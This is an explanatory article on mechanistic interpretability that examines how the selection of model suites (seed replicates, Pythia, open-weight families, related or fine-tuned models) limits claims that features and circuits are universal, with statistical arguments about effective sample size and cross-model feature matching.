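# How the choice of models limits claims that interpretability findings are universal

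## What a universality claim says and what a model suite is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Engineers choose a network's design, its training data and the procedure that adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine what it computes). The computation itself emerges from training, so interpretability researchers have to work it out afterwards. Usually they find a structure in one network and then check several others. If the structure turns up again, they often call it universal.

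*Universality* is the claim that different networks learn the same features or circuits. The claim is definite only if it specifies which networks it covers. The set of networks on which researchers test a finding is the *model suite*, and it limits how broad a claim they can support. Five networks of one design that differ only in their random starting weights support a much narrower conclusion than five networks from different developers.

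### Features, circuits and the parts of a language model

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these "curve detectors" responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

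Single neurons often make poor units of analysis, though, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore mostly look for features as *directions*, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons. If $h$ is the vector of a layer's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input) and $\phi$ is a direction, then $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that changing the feature should change the related behaviour. They regard straight directions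 as an approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches for such directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

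so that the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second pushes most coefficients towards zero. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, a candidate feature. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 of them. The catch for cross-model work is that researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model. As *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, points out, the dictionaries of two models have no correspondence to begin with. Latent 1,207 in one has nothing to do with latent 1,207 in the other until somebody constructs a matching.

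Most current language models are *transformers*. Before a transformer processes text, a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analyses a passage in which "The Dursleys" is split into four tokens, the last of them "leys". Another model's tokenizer may split the phrase differently, and then the two models do not share the token positions at which one would compare them.

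At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving normalisation aside, its value after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. The MLP blocks transform each position separately. The attention blocks move information between positions, and each of them consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. A head assigns weights to the positions in the text so far and copies information from those with high weight. Some heads do something very simple, such as putting most of their weight on the token just before.

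A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a circuit that detects cars by combining windows at the top of an image region with wheels at the bottom. In language models the best-known circuit is the one around *induction heads*, which continue a pattern that has already occurred. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It takes two heads in different layers to do this:

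1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position of "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head puts its weight on the position with that trace, and raises the probability of the token standing there.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one head cannot do both jobs in an ordinary transformer, because "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information. The circuit also works on sequences of random tokens, so it implements a general rule rather than storing memorised phrases.

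### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks and labelled all three speculative. The first two were that features are the basic units of networks and that weighted connections join them into circuits. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues offered two low-level visual features as evidence. They showed curve detectors and detectors for a change from coarse to fine detail (a cue to the edge of an object) in four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of such features in networks trained on Places365 instead of the usual ImageNet pictures. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that better evidence would involve characterising several features properly, then showing that those very features form in many models, and then showing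 that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation between neurons is too weak a test, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features.

If the universality hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile what *Zoom In* calls a "periodic table of visual features", and findings from one model would apply to all of them. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society, study each, and "hope they stop changing every year". *Zoom In* also considers intermediate cases, where only some lessons carry over from one model to another. It says that circuits research could continue even if universality fails, but would be a different kind of research.

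Later definitions of universality are similar but not identical. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda define it as different models learning similar features and circuits on similar tasks, while *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes it as networks converging on similar algorithms. The experiment by Chughtai and colleagues shows why the difference matters. They trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups and found that the networks consistently used one general algorithm, built from a family of circuits that the researchers could describe completely. Which circuits from the family a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary, so universality held for the algorithm but not for the precise circuit.

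Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. Weak universality means that models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality means that their internal representations also converge on a common form. They conclude that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version, but that the strong version has less support and relies on similarity scores that recent work has found fragile. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing which level of description stays the same when conditions change, because an algorithm can persist even when the components that implement it do not.

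So a universality claim must specify at least what recurs and in which models. Much of the literature specifies neither precisely. Two papers raise objections that seem fair. *What, Where, and How* objects that most work treats universality as a single yes-or-no question, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) objects that the hypothesis "lacks operational specification".

### Model instances and three kinds of suite

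A precise definition of a single model helps with the second specification. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a *model instance* $m_{A,\theta,D}$ as a system with a particular architecture $A$, set of initial parameters $\theta$ and training dataset $D$. Changing any of the three produces a different instance. For example, GPT-2 retrained from a new random initialization is a different instance from the GPT-2 that OpenAI released, even if both have the same name.

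Trott then applies the terms of sampling. The instances a researcher studies are a sample, and a general conclusion is about some population beyond it. That population is easy to name in a survey of voters but usually not in interpretability, and nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would look like.

The smallest change that yields a new instance is a change of *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed fixes the initial parameters and commonly also the order of the training data. The first kind of suite consists of *seed replicates*, which are models trained with the same recipe and different seeds. The MultiBERTs are 25 replicates of BERT, an early transformer that encodes text without generating it. Replicates are far from identical. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared small language models'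 answers on multiple-choice tests and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 by the end of training. If a finding disappears in the replicates, it depended on chance details of one training run.

A second kind of suite is a *size ladder*, a series of models of increasing size trained with one recipe. Interpretability researchers most often use Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research rather than performance. The original release has eight sizes, from 70 million parameters in 6 layers to 12 billion in 36. The developers trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an English-language corpus of about 300 billion tokens, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each series, all models processed the same data in the same order, with one tokenizer built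 for the Pile. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, starting before the first step. The other suites in the developers' comparison, including GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM, offered between 1 and 30.

Pythia has since gained smaller models and now comes in ten sizes, starting at 14 million parameters. van der Wal and colleagues also added nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million), so Pythia is now a set of seed replicates as well. The new seeds change both the initial parameters and how the training software packs documents into sequences. Two of the 410-million runs had sudden spikes in training loss and ended as outliers in accuracy. Someone who had studied only one of those two runs could not have known it was unusual. Above 410 million parameters, Pythia has one run per size and corpus.

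Even in a suite as controlled as Pythia, the models differ in more than size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00012 as the models grow, and their shape changes irregularly. For example, the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, but the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. A "size effect" in Pythia is therefore the combined effect of size, learning rate and shape.

The third kind is a collection of publicly released models, such as versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. These models differ in architecture, data, tokenizer and size all at once, and often the developer has not disclosed the data. Models from different developers can also share training data. According to Biderman and colleagues, the developers of GPT-J, OPT and Megatron-Turing NLG all used data from the Pile too.

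### A ladder of claims

Universality claims range from modest to sweeping, and one can order them by what must vary among the models in a suite before a claim has any support.

| Claim about a finding | What must vary among the tested models | Example of a suite |
|---|---|---|
| It exists in one model | Nothing | One instance |
| It recurs across seeds | Initial parameters, data order | Ten runs of Pythia-160M |
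| It recurs across sizes | Depth, width, number of heads | Pythia from 14M to 12B |
| It recurs across families | Training corpus, tokenizer, details of design | Pythia, Llama and Gemma |
| It recurs across architectures | The basic kind of computation | Transformers and Mamba |
| It holds in all language models | Everything, including models nobody has built yet | None |

Each step requires a new kind of variation among the models, which adding more models of the same sort does not provide. Training Pythia-160M with a hundred more seeds would give a precise estimate of how often a feature forms under that recipe, but it would not show whether the feature forms under another tokenizer, because every run would use the same one. Similarly, testing the whole Pythia suite would leave open whether a finding holds for languages other than English. For the step across architectures, Wang and colleagues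 compared transformers with Mamba, which carries information forward in a recurrent state and has no attention heads. A claim about attention heads would have to be reworded before it could be tested on Mamba.

If a feature recurs in one released model from each of five families, it has survived changes of seed, size and data together, which supports the universality claim. But if the feature is missing from two of the five, nobody can tell which of the differences between the models was responsible. A controlled suite covers less variation, but when a finding fails to hold across it, there are few possible causes.

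No suite reaches the last step, because no sample contains future models. The claim needs support beyond the number of models tested, and research on induction heads suggests what that support might be. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads never form in ordinary one-layer models, so "All language models have induction heads" is false. The mechanism has two steps, which explains the exception. It also led to a prediction that one layer would be enough if the architecture let a head combine the current token's matching information with the previous token's. When the researchers made that change, one-layer models did show the sharp gain in using earlier context that they had lacked before. Knowing why the mechanism normally needs two layers supports a claim about untested models better than testing one more transformer would.

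This ladder is easily confused with the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses that hierarchy, which applies within a single model. If activations at some layer predict that the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there, but it takes an intervention to show that changing the activations changes the refusals. The two ladders are independent. A study that firmly establishes a causal effect in one instance doesn't show that the effect occurs in others, and finding a correlation in thirty instances isn't enough to establish causation in any of them.

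### Five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond

A universality claim also states what recurs across models. Suppose a researcher identifies a circuit in one model as head 1 of layer 3 and head 1 of layer 4. Head numbering within a layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer, so there is no reason to expect the same pair in another instance, even one with the same architecture and data. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier comparisons that requiring components to match exactly is too strict. Trott proposes five other ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond, and induction heads correspond in four of them.

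The first is function. Two heads correspond if both pass the same test, wherever they are in their models. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the probability of that following token. Heads in models of many sizes pass this test. Trott regards function as the minimum condition for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and probably the only strictly necessary one.

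Position can be absolute ("always layer 3") or relative ("about halfway up"). Only relative position makes sense for comparing models of different depth, and induction heads do tend to appear at similar relative positions.

Timing refers to when in training a mechanism appears. In Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although the researchers had only about 15 snapshots for the large models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similarly sudden onset in small transformers on an artificial task, where the loss fell sharply as the circuit formed. Mechanisms that appear at the same time need not appear in the same position. Trott measured previous-token heads in Pythia and found much more agreement in timing than in position.

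Induction heads almost by definition involve a relation to another part of the model, since each depends on an earlier head that passes on the previous token. The small-transformer study tested this division of labour by cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, which showed that the second-layer heads were producing the answer and that the first layer contributed through what it passed to them.

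The last respect is place in weight space: the mechanism would occupy the same region among the possible parameter values, or show the same geometric arrangement. Trott does not claim this for induction heads, and there is a good reason to doubt the simplest form of it. No operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes. Take any rotation matrix $R$ and replace every residual vector $h$ by $Rh$. If every weight matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $WR^\top$, then

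$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh,$$

and with a matching change to the matrices that write to the stream, the network computes what it did before (again leaving normalisation aside) with quite different numbers in it. Two seeds can therefore arrive at the same computation in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* finds this pattern in a two-layer transformer and in Pythia-70M, where feature directions from different seeds match after a suitable rotation and disagree without one. Whether such seeds "have the same features" depends on whether the claim allows for the rotation, which is a good reason to state it.

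### Whether interpretability needs general claims at all

All of this might be too much to ask if interpretability were *idiographic*, describing individual cases as a biographer does, rather than *nomothetic*, looking for general laws. A correct account of one model would then be complete without any statement about others, and Trott concedes that generalisation would not matter to the field. But he argues that its practitioners do not treat it this way, because they speak of universal circuits as a goal. *Zoom In* gave a practical motive for this goal, because the field's task is far harder if it must start afresh with every model.

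This answer describes what researchers want more than what they can have. Some research is legitimately about a single model, as when a developer examines a model before releasing it. But a developer who then applies the same probe or list of features to the next version is making a general claim based on one model.

A related objection is that automated tools will soon map the circuits of any new model on demand, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott answers that even with a large stock of single-model descriptions, researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models resemble one another and how they differ. He finds it harder to dismiss the practical problem that the models available for study are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. Most developers release neither extra seeds nor training checkpoints, and they build models for commercial or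 specific research purposes.

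## How models get into a suite and how many they count for

Researchers can usually include a model in a suite only if its weights (the learned parameters) are public. They also tend to choose models that they already have tools for and that can do the task they are studying. A suite is therefore not a random sample of neural networks. These conditions limit which models a universality claim can be about before anyone runs an experiment. The models that meet them are also often related, in which case twelve may carry little more information than four.

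### Open weights and old habits

Researchers need a model's weights to read its activations, or to change an activation and watch the output. A company that sells access to a closed model returns only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so outsiders can compare its outputs with those of other models but can't look for a circuit. A model's size can also keep researchers from studying its internals. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran 32 open models of up to 32 billion parameters themselves. They could reach the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 only through an online interface, and had to estimate its predictions by sampling 24 first tokens for each prompt.

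Researchers who use only open models give up little capability, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by only months. The open models that interpretability researchers commonly study are much older. The technical reports for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 date from July, August and December 2024, so these models were at least two years old by late 2026. Most of the lag therefore comes from researchers' choices rather than from developers keeping models closed.

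Researchers have good reasons for these choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts inside language models. They tested four models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion), Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) and GPT-2 Small (117 million). They selected for prominence in the field and for a spread of sizes, families and capability, although they note that few people had studied Qwen2.5. A prominent model comes with earlier results to compare against and with ready-made tools. For instance, Mueller and colleagues could download sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 instead of training their own.

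Compute limits also favour small models. The most direct way to find a circuit is to replace the activation on one connection at a time and measure the effect, which takes more runs the more connections a model has. Of the four language models, Mueller and colleagues report results for this method only on GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the field's research had covered three model families: convolutional image networks, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. They use "family" for a broad type of architecture, so Llama, Gemma and Qwen would all count as GPT-based. They point out that someone who studies only transformers can't tell which observations are peculiar to transformers. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers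 as an open problem.

### Models that fail the task

Researchers can only study how a model performs a task if the model can perform it. Mueller and colleagues write that for an analysis to be meaningful, the model "generally should be able to perform the task well". This condition is reasonable, but it shrinks a suite quickly as tasks get harder.

One task is indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuit results for this task cover all four models. Results for GPT-2 Small are missing from a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, which it answers correctly 6% of the time. For ARC, a dataset of school science questions, the results cover Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on the easier set and only Llama 3.1 on the harder set. Qwen2.5 is missing from the easier set even though it answers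 73% of those four-option questions correctly.

Llama 3.1 is also the only model left for arithmetic, partly for a reason unrelated to ability. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, so an answer such as 38 takes two tokens, and Mueller and colleagues excluded both from the circuit comparison. Tokenizers restrict the inputs too, because every name in the sentences about Mary and John must be a single token in all of the models tested. Adding a model with another vocabulary could therefore shorten the list of names.

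Whether a model counts as capable depends on the scoring. When the models generate freely, Llama 3.1 gets 71% of the indirect-object sentences right, compared with 92% for GPT-2 Small. When the scoring only compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two names, all four models get 100%. GPT-2 Small's failure at multiple choice depends less on the scoring, since the same change raises its accuracy only to 30%, and guessing would give 25%.

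If every model that passes has the same mechanism, researchers can conclude that models that succeed at the task have it, but they have learned nothing about models that fail. They also can't conclude that the mechanism makes models succeed, because the failing models might have it too and lack something else, such as the scientific facts. To find out, someone would have to look for the mechanism in models that get the answers wrong. For the part of the benchmark that locates concepts, Mueller and colleagues instead discard every example that the model answers incorrectly, so they select examples within each model as well as selecting models.

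### Relatives under different names

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data, and *distillation* is training a model on another model's outputs. A model's *lineage* is its ancestry through these processes or through reused training data, and it is often unclear from the model's name. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Llama 3.1 8B, and made other models in the same series from versions of Qwen2.5. A suite containing a Llama, a Qwen and one of these DeepSeek models therefore has only two independent starting points.

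Relatedness leaves traces in what models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to measure it in 111 open and 45 closed models. They let each model continue a set of short passages many times. If $P_A(t \mid c)$ is the frequency with which model $A$ continues passage $c$ with text $t$, the similarity of two models is

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{c,t} P_A(t \mid c)\,P_B(t \mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c,t} P_A(t \mid c)^2 \,\sum_{c,t} P_B(t \mid c)^2}}.$$

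The similarity between two models is 1 if they produce each continuation with the same frequency and 0 if they never produce the same continuation. Because models use different tokenizers, Yax and colleagues compared only the first four characters of each continuation. They then used the similarities to build a family tree of the models.

The tree largely recovered the known families. When the passages came from mathematical texts, it exactly matched the true tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is public. But it mixed together OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from three different developers. Yax and colleagues link this to training data, because OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models all learned from versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. A suite with one model from each of these families would have less varied training data than a reader would expect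 from the names.

Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on the one with 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

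More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. A suite that admits only capable models therefore also selects for similar ones. This similarity may be an example of what the universality hypothesis predicts, that good models become alike without being related, so it shouldn't all be attributed to shared ancestry. The regression can't separate the two explanations, because developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to control for it.

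### How much shared data matters

*TokenPrint* compares pairs of models whose relationship is documented. Wu and colleagues gave each model 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens that the model ranked highest two layers before the end. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on either list. This raw score is misleading because two models with the same tokenizer will share some common tokens whatever the prompt. They therefore subtracted a *null baseline*, the score to expect when the relation of interest is absent. They calculated it by comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a *different* prompt. The correction matters because the baseline ranged from 0.027 for pairs of Llama models to 0.128 for pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

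| Relationship | Pairs | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.349 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.332 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 36 | 0.276 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.248 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.166 |

The top row compares Pythia models of three sizes. They share no weights, yet they resemble each other about as much as a fine-tuned model resembles its base. The row has only three pairs, all from one developer, but results from other developers' models support the finding. On a version of the score taken from the final output, RWKV models trained on the Pile, which are recurrent networks rather than transformers, were as similar to Pythia models as Pythia models were to each other (0.43). Cerebras-GPT, which another organisation trained on the Pile with a different tokenizer, scored 0.35,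 and unrelated pairs scored 0.15. A researcher who finds a feature in both Pythia and a Pile-trained RWKV has therefore varied the architecture but not the training data.

The Pythia models resembled each other before they had learned the answers to the factual prompts, so equal capability can't explain that early resemblance. Wu and colleagues followed two of the models through training. After 0.7% of training, the corrected similarity was already 0.25, but the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the prompts.

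These scores describe predictions and don't directly measure how similar two models' internal features are. Lineage is easier to recognise near the output than in earlier layers. When Wu and colleagues compared a pair of models from the same lineage group with a pair from different groups, the related pair scored higher about 90% of the time at the output but only 72% a quarter of the way through the network.

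In the same experiments, the effect of model size depended on the model family. Wu and colleagues measured how far a model's top 20 tokens at three-quarters of its depth overlap with its final top 20. In Qwen3 the overlap fell from 0.39 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 0.01 in the largest (32 billion). In Gemma 2 it fell from 0.23 at 9 billion to 0.12 at 27 billion. Someone who tested only these two families would probably report that larger language models reach their final predictions later. But Pythia showed no trend, with overlaps of 0.45, 0.47 and 0.44 at 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

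Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause is something about how developers train their larger models, not size alone. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't identify the specific cause. Unlike the Pythia models, the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models had also been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

### What a perfect result can rule out

Assume for a moment that the models in a suite are independent random draws from some population, and that a share $p$ of the population has the mechanism. The probability that all $n$ models in the suite have it is $p^n$. At 95% confidence, the researchers can reject any value of $p$ that makes this probability smaller than 0.05. The smallest value they can't reject is $0.05^{1/n}$, so the share of models *without* the mechanism could be as large as

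$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Finding a mechanism in all five models tested is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 45% of the population lacking it. For 11 models, the number used in one study of transferring directions between models, the figure is 24%. It falls below 5% only after 59 models without an exception.

Related models count for less. Statisticians have the same problem when they survey pupils from a few schools, because two pupils from one school tend to be more alike than two from different schools. If each family contributes $m$ models to a suite of $n$, and $r$ is the correlation between models of the same family, then the *effective number of models* is

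$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0$ every model counts in full, and with $r = 1$ each family counts as one model. For 12 models from 3 families, four from each, with $r = 0.8$, the effective number is $n_{\text{eff}} = 12/(1 + 3 \times 0.8)$, or about 3.5. Putting 3.5 into the first formula gives roughly 57%, compared with 22% for 12 independent models. Adding more models from the same three families barely raises the effective number, which can never exceed $3/0.8 = 3.75$. Adding a fourth family of four models would raise it to 4.7.

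The value 0.8 is only an example, and the right value depends on the finding. A feature that reflects the training data may be nearly constant within a family, while one that depends on the random seed may vary a lot. If every model has the mechanism, $r$ has to be estimated from other findings, because there is no variation to compare within and between families.

Both calculations assume that models are sampled at random, but no suite is built that way. Researchers pick models that are open, familiar and capable, and nobody knows how these models' mechanisms differ from those of other models. The percentages therefore show how little a small suite would establish even under ideal sampling. They also depend only on the number of models, so an explanation of why a mechanism forms, such as the one for induction heads, can justify more confidence.

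### Why pairs are not independent observations

Many cross-model tests produce a score for each pair of models. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and the 32 models in *TokenPrint* form 496. These scores are not independent observations, because the pairs share models. Each of the 11 models is in 10 of the 55 pairs, so one unusual model lowers 10 scores.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the score of models $i$ and $j$ be $s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the tendency of model $i$ to resemble other models, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If these terms are independent, with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average over all pairs has variance

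$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

The first term shrinks with the number of models, and only the second shrinks with the number of pairs. If differences between models dominate, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 3.2 for 11 models and 5.6 for 32.

Wu and colleagues avoid this mistake when they test whether models of the same lineage are more alike. They shuffle the lineage labels among the 32 models, rather than among the pairs, which preserves the dependence between pairs. After each of 10,000 shuffles, they recompute the difference in similarity between same-lineage pairs and other pairs. The real difference is 9.5 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled ones, so the effect of lineage is not an artefact of treating pairs as independent.

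Wu and colleagues calculated the intervals for the average similarities in the table by resampling the prompts. The intervals are narrow, within 0.013 of each average. For the three Pythia pairs, the interval shows how much the average would change with other prompts, but not what three other models would have scored.

### Five hundred adapters on one base

A large suite can have the same problem. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that neural networks converge to shared subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". A subspace here is a small set of directions in the space of possible weights. The method has three steps:

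1. Take the same layer from many models of one architecture and subtract the average weights.
2. Find the directions along which the remaining weights vary most.
3. Rebuild each model from a few of those directions and test whether it still works.

The main sets of models are very different in origin.

| Models | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One base model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Unfiltered downloads |
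| GPT-2 models | 177 | Unfiltered downloads |
| LLaMA3-8B models | 50 | Fine-tuned |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
| 3D shape generators | 20 | From scratch |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | From scratch |

An *adapter* is a small addition to a trained model. The type used here, LoRA, keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an update $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The 500 adapters therefore all use the same Mistral-7B weights and differ in the task they learned. Together with the fine-tuned LLaMA models, they make up about 550 of the 1,200.

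The 500 adapters count as one family when the claim is about neural networks in general. With $r = 0.8$ their effective number is $500/(1 + 499 \times 0.8)$, or about 1.25, and even with $r = 0.1$ it is below 10. They are a much better sample for a claim about further adapters on Mistral-7B. Kaushik and colleagues found that adapters for tasks left out of the analysis still performed well after reconstruction, and that storing all 500 in the shared form took 19 times less memory.

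The vision transformers and GPT-2 models are harder to count because Kaushik and colleagues downloaded them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face without filtering. Yax and colleagues observe that most newly released models inherit weights or training data from existing ones, so the hundreds of models in such a collection can't be counted as independent without tracing where each came from.

The clearest evidence on initialization comes from the models trained from scratch. For the ResNet-50 set, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt each of five classifiers from directions found in the other eight. When they kept enough directions to cover 80% of the variance, the rebuilt classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. When they kept only enough to cover 60%, the average fell to 56.7%.

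However, Kaushik and colleagues compare only small units in this test. They split each convolutional layer into its separate spatial filters, and a 3-by-3 filter has only nine numbers. Splitting layers this way avoids the problem that separately trained networks order their channels arbitrarily, but it ignores which channels the filters connect. The result supports the claim that small filters in ResNet-50 have similar shapes across datasets, which is much weaker than the claim that whole layers share a subspace.

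Reconstruction of the 3D generators kept 95% of the variance, but their average error against the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087. Kaushik and colleagues consider both sets poorly suited to estimating a subspace, largely because they contain so few models.

They also call the subspaces "architecture-specific" and say that no current method can compare subspaces between architectures. So "universal" covers different tasks and datasets within one architecture, and the analysis can't test whether two architectures have anything in common. The Mistral adapters don't even support the weaker claim that subspaces recur across seeds, because all 500 start from the same trained weights.

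## Matching features between separately trained models

Researchers can't directly match the weights of two models with different architectures, but they can run both models on the same text. If a neuron or sparse autoencoder latent in one model is active on the same words as one in the other, the two may represent the same feature. This method doesn't require a list of concepts or a guess about which layer a feature should be in. So far, though, researchers have mostly applied it to models that share a tokenizer and often training data. Even between such models, a missing match may be due to the autoencoder rather than the model.

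### How correlation matching works

To match the units of model A with those of model B, researchers take four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, usually thousands or millions of tokens.
2. Record every unit's activation at every token, so that unit $i$ of model A has a list of values $v_i^A$.
3. Calculate the correlation between each unit of A and each unit of B.
4. Pair each unit of A with the unit of B that gives the highest correlation.

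The score of unit $i$ is its maximum pairwise correlation,

$$\rho_i^{A\to B}=\max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i^A-\mu_i^A)(v_j^B-\mu_j^B)\right]}{\sigma_i^A\,\sigma_j^B},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a unit's mean and standard deviation over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the two activations always rise and fall in proportion. The scores depend on the direction of the comparison. Two units of A can have the same best partner in B, and that partner can correlate best with a third unit of A.

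The formula multiplies the two units' activations at token 500, so token 500 has to be the same piece of text in both models. It usually isn't if the models use different tokenizers. Averaging over whole words would restore the alignment, but it would blur any feature that responds to part of a word. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also tried pairing features by meaning alone, which worked for only some examples.

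Researchers usually compare only models with the same tokenizer, which rules out pairs such as Llama and Gemma. Most of the remaining pairs come from one developer or, like Pythia and the small Mamba models, were trained on the same corpus. Even high correlations between such models can't show that a feature would also appear in models trained on different data.

The other difficulty is that the highest of many correlations tends to be high even when nothing real lies behind it. Suppose that the units are unrelated and the $n$ tokens are independent. Each correlation then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the highest of $m$ such correlations is roughly

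$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

With 98,304 candidates, the number of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the largest correlation expected by chance is 0.15 for 1,000 tokens but less than 0.001 for 100 million. This estimate is too low for autoencoder latents, because each of them is inactive on nearly every token. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active on about two of the 22,500 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for the Gemma models. If any of the other model's 16,384 latents is active on just those two tokens by chance, the correlation will be close to 1.

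More text removes this kind of accident, but units in two trained models can also correlate because they respond to the same regularities in the text, such as common words or the beginnings of documents. A good null baseline preserves those regularities and removes only the relation researchers want to test.

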